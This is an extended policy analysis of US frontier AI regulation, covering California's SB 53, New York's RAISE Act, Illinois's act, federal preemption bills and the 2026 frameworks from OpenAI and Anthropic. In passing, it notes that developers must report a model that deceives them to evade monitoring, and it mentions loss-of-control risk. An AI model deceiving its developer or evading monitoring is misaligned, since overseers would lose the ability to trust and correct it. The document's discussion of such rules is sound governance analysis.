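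Disclosure laws avoid the main legal difficulty with SB 1047, under which a judge would have had to decide what reasonable care meant. A company can describe its safety methods before anyone agrees on which methods are good enough. But because disclosure laws don't require the methods to be good enough, a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. At that point, the bill required independent audits from 2030 to verify what companies disclosed. A California State Assembly analysis explained that the late date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement in September.

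### What the three laws require

The table uses the statutes' own text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois start date is from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

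| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
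| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Each law has two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", who must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold and has the heavier duties. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk these fines.

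A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and manages models used only internally. The laws set no minimum standard for any of this. Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model that could help make a biological weapon until outside testers have checked the safeguards. If the company releases such a model without that check, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the framework had promised only to consider outside testing, the same release would probably be lawful. A company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

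All three states define a reportable incident the same way, and that definition is probably more important than their differing reporting deadlines. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a frontier model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. Developers do have to report deception by a model, even if nobody is hurt, when the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

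The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow on cyberattacks. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help to a person making a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step, even though Britain's cyber agency warned in November 2026 about attacks by people using AI tools.

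New York and Illinois also require registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Altman proposed "licensing or registration" to senators in 2023, and registration is the lighter option. Neither state can refuse to register a developer on the grounds that its model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

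The laws are poorly equipped to keep the compute threshold current. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that addressing those risks may require another law. New York's new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can at least write rules and consider further reporting requirements without a legislative vote.

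### What the bills lost in negotiation

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Besides dropping the audits, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the new threshold. Legislators also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, instead of publishing the assessments, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

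Legislators also narrowed the whistleblower protection, which had been unusually broad in SB 1047. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It does not protect contractors, including outside specialists hired to attack a model. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law now covers somewhat more, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

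The RAISE Act changed much more. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was close to SB 1047. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covered developers spending at least $100 million on training and required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. It would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

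Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and a 2026 amendment replaced its main article with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. The amendment removed the release ban, the duty to have safeguards and the whistleblower provisions, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline and added the new office and the registration duty. It also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe, from 100 or more to more than 50. An early draft of the act had also required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

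OpenAI seems to have had considerable influence on both laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that sponsored SB 53, accused the company of working to weaken that bill and of pressing Hochul to bring New York's law into line with it. Calvin is hardly neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also told Politico that the company had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions, but Calvin and Lehane agree that OpenAI tried to shape both laws.

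### What the companies asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Its letter of support, reproduced by the Assembly committee, argued that the bill would require every large developer to follow practices Anthropic had already adopted. It warned that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The bill would therefore require little new work from Anthropic, but the company would no longer be free to drop those practices. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, although a year earlier it had thought that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

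The law also went further than Anthropic's proposal by including measures to protect model weights and systems from intruders. CSIS compared nine sets of frontier rules and found such measures in all but Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework, which the company had written as a model for legislators.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small developer could build a dangerous model and citing DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar point about company size. The objection is reasonable, but meeting it would have widened the law, even though these groups wanted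 a lighter one.

OpenAI's position changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws. By May 2026 it had endorsed the Illinois bill, including the annual audits that California and New York had dropped. Calvin told Politico that he had expected OpenAI to fight the audits and was pleasantly surprised. In August the company asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

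Lehane told Politico that large Democratic states were going to regulate AI in any case, so the only question was how they would do it. The industry's campaign for a federal law to block state rules was failing at the time, so the change looks like a response to defeat in Washington, though that does not make OpenAI's support for audits less useful.

### Reverse federalism

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism". A few large states would pass laws that mirror one another instead of waiting for Congress to set a national standard. Developers would then follow those rules everywhere, creating a national standard in practice that Congress could later write into federal law. Lehane says the state laws should share three elements: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent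 audits.

Laws in a few states may be enough to set a national standard, because a company would gain little by writing a separate safety framework for other states, such as Texas. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states with these laws make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework".

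Some critics think states should not have this power. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that a farmer can build different pig pens for Californian customers, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. One state's rules on development therefore affect the whole country. This is a strong argument against conflicting rules about how to train a model, but a weaker one against laws that mainly require documents, especially when each state requires nearly the same ones.

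The plan's best defence is that it has produced binding law while Congress has not. SB 53 took effect five months before members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Before signing the Illinois act, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. The state laws also allow for future federal rules. A developer can meet California's or New York's incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has accepted as at least equally strict. Illinois allows this for the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable audits.

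Lehane's other argument, that a patchwork of laws would divert startups' resources, is weaker. Startups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of these duties, and those that train no frontier models are exempt from all of them.

The main criticism is that the states are converging on terms the industry chose. Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states and Congress never passed one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Individuals cannot sue under the New York and Illinois frontier laws either, and in California only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. CSIS compared frontier bills and found that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry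 practice became law. None of the newer bills, for example, requires a developer to be able to shut its model down, as SB 1047 would have.

Lehane also warns states against "policy creep" and says they should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. But these laws are mostly about biological weapons and major cyberattacks, which are national security risks. Taken literally, his advice would let states collect documents about the gravest dangers but not examine the models themselves. Federal experts are better equipped to examine them, but federal testing before release was still voluntary when he wrote.

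Illinois's law is the best evidence that the shared standard can become stricter. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give it access to unredacted material, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will check whether the company complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework, and assess its internal controls. A company that ignored its framework would be exposed, but one that carefully followed a weak framework would pass. A pending Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan would also require audits, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional. If the next few states copy Illinois rather than California, it will be harder to argue that reverse federalism only produces the weakest law the industry can get.

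So far, these laws have displaced stricter frontier rules more clearly than they have displaced broad AI law. New York replaced its original RAISE Act with a version based on California's law, but the final New York and Illinois acts expressly leave other legal duties in place. California and Illinois bar cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which does not affect state rules on hiring or lending. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, offered developers more protection. It proposed to free them from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

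### Compliance since January 2026

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and there is little public evidence yet of how well it works. Safety frameworks are the easiest part to check, but they reveal little about the law's effect because the main developers already had them. In a 2025 letter, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches to its own. SB 53 added a penalty for breaking the framework or misleading the public about it. The penalty's effect will show mainly when following a framework would delay a valuable product, and outsiders may not learn about such cases.

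Incident reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries of them that do not name companies. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must also publish anonymized summaries of whistleblower reports. Until then, the public has no official figures on incidents or whistleblower reports. A researcher who suspects that a company has broken its framework can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty.

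In November 2026, while California was still working out how to apply SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices would affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Later that month, the Governor of California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would go beyond SB 53, which leaves each company to set its own.

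A low number of incidents in the first summary could mean that developers are managing their models well, that they are failing to report incidents, or that thefts and near misses did not count because nobody was hurt.

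## Federal frontier bills and the preemption of state law

Congress could replace all three state laws with a single federal one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to remove state AI rules without putting much in their place. In 2026 two House members instead proposed federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for limiting some of the states' power over AI companies. They published two versions seven weeks apart. The second would take much less power from the states than the first, but would do so permanently.

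### Preemption without a federal rule

Two months after OpenAI's March 2025 request for relief from state AI laws, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium would have preempted every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Generally applicable laws, such as a ban on racial discrimination by any employer, do not single out AI.

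Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, examined how likely the moratorium was to void existing state laws in five areas, including consumer protection and children's online safety, and warned about its broad language. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

Republicans tried again in the autumn. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes a last-minute attempt on 20 November to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. No one had yet published the wording, and this attempt also failed. A draft executive order on the same subject had leaked on 19 November, and President Trump signed the final order on 11 December 2025.

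An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also called for a proposal to Congress for national preemption that would exempt state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. The Justice Department's support for xAI's case against Colorado fits this policy.

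None of these attempts fits the concentration reading, because none came with binding rules for frontier developers.

### OpenAI's blueprint

By June 2026 OpenAI was offering to accept binding duties in exchange for preemption of state law. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require frontier developers to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. They would also have to report serious incidents, including unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI took many of these requirements from the state laws. It also opposed blanket exemptions from liability.

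The main addition is a bigger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests some models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI wants CAISI to become a permanent institution with its own funding, access to classified computers, and help from government experts on weapons and hacking. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release.

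CAISI could recommend changes but not require them. If it found that a new model gave useful help with making a pathogen and recommended better safeguards before release, the developer could still legally release the model the next day, provided it published the finding and explained its response. Releasing it would embarrass the developer and might matter in a later lawsuit.

It is reasonable to build CAISI before giving it more work, but OpenAI also gave no date by which it should be ready. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had the same weakness.

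Evaluations before release can miss what a company does with a model internally. OpenAI was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It therefore proposed that assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine internal uses of highly capable models and progress towards recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had just assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI preferred a civilian body.

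The preemption request was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It covered only state laws on the same frontier risks and would apply only once the federal framework was in place. OpenAI's examples of areas to leave to the states include youth protection but not hiring or lending. State laws on hiring and lending should still survive, because neither is a frontier risk.

In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules covering only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane expected OpenAI to support a bill that materially raised safety standards, but he did not name one. He also did not repeat the request for preemption, though he still presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law.

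Lehane wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills. Two would set rules for outside assessors and auditors, and a third would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. The fourth, SB 1119, would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots used by children. SB 1119 is not a frontier rule, so OpenAI's support for it counts somewhat against the displacement reading. But all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

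### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft two days after OpenAI's blueprint. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued that a policy on such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock describes the draft as a genuine compromise in which Obernolte accepted substantial federal duties and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

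The frontier provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) resemble the state laws, though the bill also covers workforce training, research and fraud. The provisions apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework.

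The June draft would require stronger outside checks than the states do. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the draft, an evaluator licensed by CAISI would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring huge economic gains could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and there is no agreed way to estimate the benefits or the risk.

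The developer would choose and pay the evaluator, so the evaluator would have an obvious reason to be lenient. Evaluators would also have a reason to be strict, because CAISI could revoke their licences if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the draft would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Bullock found a larger gap. A developer could face penalties for failing to hire an evaluator or refusing it access, but it is unclear what would happen if the developer cooperated fully and then ignored the evaluator's recommendations.

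In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This clause is far wider than the federal duties because it applies to models of every size, including a small hiring tool. Development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws of general applicability and laws about what happens once a model is in use.

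Both the preemption and the main federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. But preemption would begin on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an evaluator. California's framework rule could therefore be void for months before its federal replacement applied, and the main federal duties would be in force for only about two of the three years in which state law was preempted.

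### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. The table compares the June draft with the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

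| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Check on whether a developer follows its framework | Licensed evaluator, every six months | Independent auditor, every year |
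| Check on whether safeguards are adequate | Licensed evaluator, for the same developers | Licensed evaluator at least every six months, only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes |
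| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The new definition of a large developer includes laboratories that spend heavily on AI but earn little, which a revenue test can miss. A laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have escaped the main duties under the June version, but the July bill covers it. However, the most demanding check, in which a licensed evaluator judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate, now applies more narrowly. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would not face that check, though it would need an auditor to confirm that it followed its framework.

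The Commerce Department would also have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the June draft only allowed it to do. Bullock thinks xAI has complied with California's law by publishing a framework with very little in it.

Like the state laws, the June draft left out cyberattacks that a person directs. The July bill adds help with a "cyber weapon" to its list, alongside biological and nuclear weapons, so it could cover such attacks if the model's help was not publicly available and the potential harm was large enough. Lawmakers made this change after Claude Mythos Preview, adjusting the bill's scope to match the danger.

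The emergency power is also a response to the events of 12 June, when, according to Bullock, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for something else and gave the company no due process, but does not judge whether the decision was wise.

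Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and, unless the danger is too urgent, gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. A provisional order can then last up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
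3. After a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the danger continues. A federal court can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The section includes the power to stop a model, which OpenAI's blueprint would deny to CAISI, but it still would not create a licensing system. It would also protect developers, because it would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

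A serious danger that was not yet imminent would be harder to address. An evaluator could find a company's safeguards inadequate, and the company would have to describe its response and publish a redacted report. Regulations might specify when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not list ignoring the evaluator's advice as a punishable violation. The bill also has no whistleblower section. The June draft had one, though Bullock considered it nearly redundant because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law.

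Finally, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic had asked for the same restriction in SB 1047. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to account for more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

### Three state laws under each text

Three examples illustrate how much states would lose. The first is a law like California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The second is a hypothetical hiring law that requires employers to tell applicants about ranking software and the software's developer to test it for racial bias before selling it. The third is a hypothetical child-safety law that bans companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

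| | Frontier safety law | Hiring law | Child-safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Displaced once federal rules exist | Survives | Survives |
| June draft | Displaced for three years | Employer's duty survives, developer's duty probably displaced | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably displaced, with no end date | Survives | Survives |

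An ordinary ban on racial discrimination by employers would survive in every row.

The June draft is the hardest to apply. It should not preempt the hiring law's requirement to notify applicants, which concerns the use of AI, but it may preempt a requirement to test a model before sale, which looks like regulation of development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement act. That seems more convincing for any duties the act places on developers than for those it places on employers, which fit the draft's exception for AI in use.

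The child-safety law forbids companies to offer a product, which also seems to regulate use, but a company might be able to comply only by training the model differently. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban effectively regulated them. A court could similarly treat a rule about chatbots as regulating training. The comparison is imperfect because the draft expressly protects state laws on "offering" AI products, so Bullock lists chatbot laws like Idaho's as ones the draft might or might not preempt.

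He is more certain about a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Because that rule explicitly governs development, the June draft would almost certainly have suspended it.

The FRONTIER Act removes most of these problems. It expressly protects state laws for minors, with no exception for rules that affect training. The hiring law survives because the three subjects on which the bill displaces state law mainly concern catastrophic risk. The bill also leaves room for tougher state frontier laws. A state could apparently require developers to be able to shut their models down, or make them liable for careless releases, since neither rule is about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A company could still argue in court that either rule conflicted with the federal scheme. The June draft would have blocked a shutdown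 requirement that applied before release.

Some of the July wording is loose. States could not enforce laws imposing "new" obligations on the three subjects, but California might argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, is not new. The clause on incident reporting also covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. A state law requiring the developer of a small biology model to report a theft of the model's weights might therefore be preempted, even though the developer had no federal duty to report. A court could read the clause more narrowly, because its heading refers to frontier AI.

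### The case for one national standard

The draft's sponsors argued for greater uniformity, and the June text describes AI development as a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness. Uniformity is currently a fairly weak reason to displace the frontier laws, because the three states' rules are nearly identical and any company that warrants regulation can handle two reporting deadlines. It would be a stronger reason if more states passed conflicting laws.

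Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, that states lack the capacity to administer their own. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. A federal agency could set auditing standards and exclude auditors who did poor work. Federal agencies also have experts and classified information that no state can match. Bullock wants the federal government to start building this capacity now because it could not do so within months in an emergency.

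Congress could accept this argument and still leave state rules in place, by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. The reason for including preemption is mainly political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that included it, and Republican votes may depend on it. Bullock would accept preemption if federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

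A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, calls it strange that some people seem content to let states effectively set federal AI policy. It argues that the White House's unpredictable blocking of models had made a deal in Congress more likely, but warns that disagreement over what the preemption clause means could prevent one.

### Objections to preemption

State lawmakers had already fended off two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports their fear that the June draft would stop them from regulating AI and limiting its worst effects. In return, both federal texts would let state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue for federal penalties, although state legislatures could not change the rules being enforced.

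The unions and consumer groups behind Demand Progress's letter raised the strong objection that the June wording would also preempt state rules on how AI behaves. Bullock's reading of the pork case supports them. The objection is much weaker against the July bill, which no longer preempts rules on development in general.

Both texts protect generally applicable laws from preemption, but it would remain uncertain what that phrase means for AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little case law on the question and expects courts to take years to settle it.

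Bullock's most important objection is that preemption could block future state laws. He expects AI's risks to become harder to deny, which would let states pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. Congress acts much less often than states do, so preemption could leave the country with a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later. This is largely why he judged the June draft net-negative.

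The July bill partly answers this objection by displacing far fewer laws and adding stronger federal powers, as Bullock wanted. But it removes the three-year limit on preemption. Unless Congress changed the law, a state could not require stricter audits in 2030, even if the federal ones had proved useless. Keeping the narrow scope and restoring the expiry date for preemption alone would fix this and give the industry a reason to help Congress keep the federal rules up to date.

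The June draft supports the displacement reading more strongly than the FRONTIER Act does. The draft would have used rules for a few large developers to suspend state law on models of every size. The FRONTIER Act mostly replaces state frontier rules with federal ones, and it leaves states free to pass broad AI law.

### After the November elections

Industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats' AI commission thought it did too little, while Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

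The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it had not become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if it does not pass by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

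## Anthropic's 2026 framework and its leaked draft bill

In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to do little beyond requiring large AI developers to disclose more about their safety work. In a New York Times essay that June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to set transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 later that year, it approved of the bill's focus on large companies and exemptions for startups, which it thought less likely to build powerful models.

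Amodei explained this caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay that set out Anthropic's new position. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence for a better law later, an argument Bommasani and colleagues also made. Amodei added that such measures had "felt like all that was possible". The 2025 position was therefore partly a guess about what legislators would accept, so it is a poor guide to how much regulation Anthropic thought the risk warranted.

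### Testing models like aircraft

By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had convinced Amodei that frontier models were a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security, and he believed biological risks might soon follow. He wanted the government to regulate them like cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. His main example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release if a model fell short of high safety standards.

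Anthropic's proposal is weaker than this comparison suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the government found something wrong, and the framework does not require an outside evaluation before each release. Amodei expected, however, that stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps quite soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

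With products that AI helps people create, however, Amodei worried more that regulators would slow progress than that they would miss important risks, because agencies used to a slower pace would receive more applications than they could handle. His main example was medicine. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail. He wanted agencies to prepare, for instance, to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests and to approve unusually effective treatments faster.

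This goes further than the usual concentration reading because Amodei wanted both strict rules for a few models and faster approval for some of their uses. The argument is persuasive for drugs, where people die because of delays and regulators already review every product. It has little bearing on hiring software, which needs no approval. Anthropic proposed help such as wage insurance and tax incentives for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but these measures would not help an applicant rejected by biased software.

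### What the Advanced AI Framework asks for

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. The framework's scope depends on training compute and on a company's AI revenue or research spending. Its compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. A government agency would review the criteria every year, and Anthropic accepted that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually have to supplement or replace the compute threshold.

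At least every six months, a developer would publish a report on the risk that remained, after its safeguards, in each of Anthropic's four categories: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. The report would cover the models it sold and any substantially riskier ones that it used only internally. Someone reading the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything. A company could not meet this standard if it redacted the alarming parts, but only someone who has seen the full version can tell whether it has.

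An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would do this. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. The company could keep confidential material out of the review but could not generally restrict anything else, including criticism of its conduct during the review. Anthropic was also worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them.

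The framework would also fill a gap in the state laws by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so a large developer could face a fine far above California's $1 million maximum.

Anthropic was least definite about how the government should block a model. It offered legislators a set of options to combine, built around an agency that could act on any of four grounds:

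1. The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court. Any temporary emergency measures would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Legislators could also bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

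The conditions for preemption were much firmer. The federal rules would have to be at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

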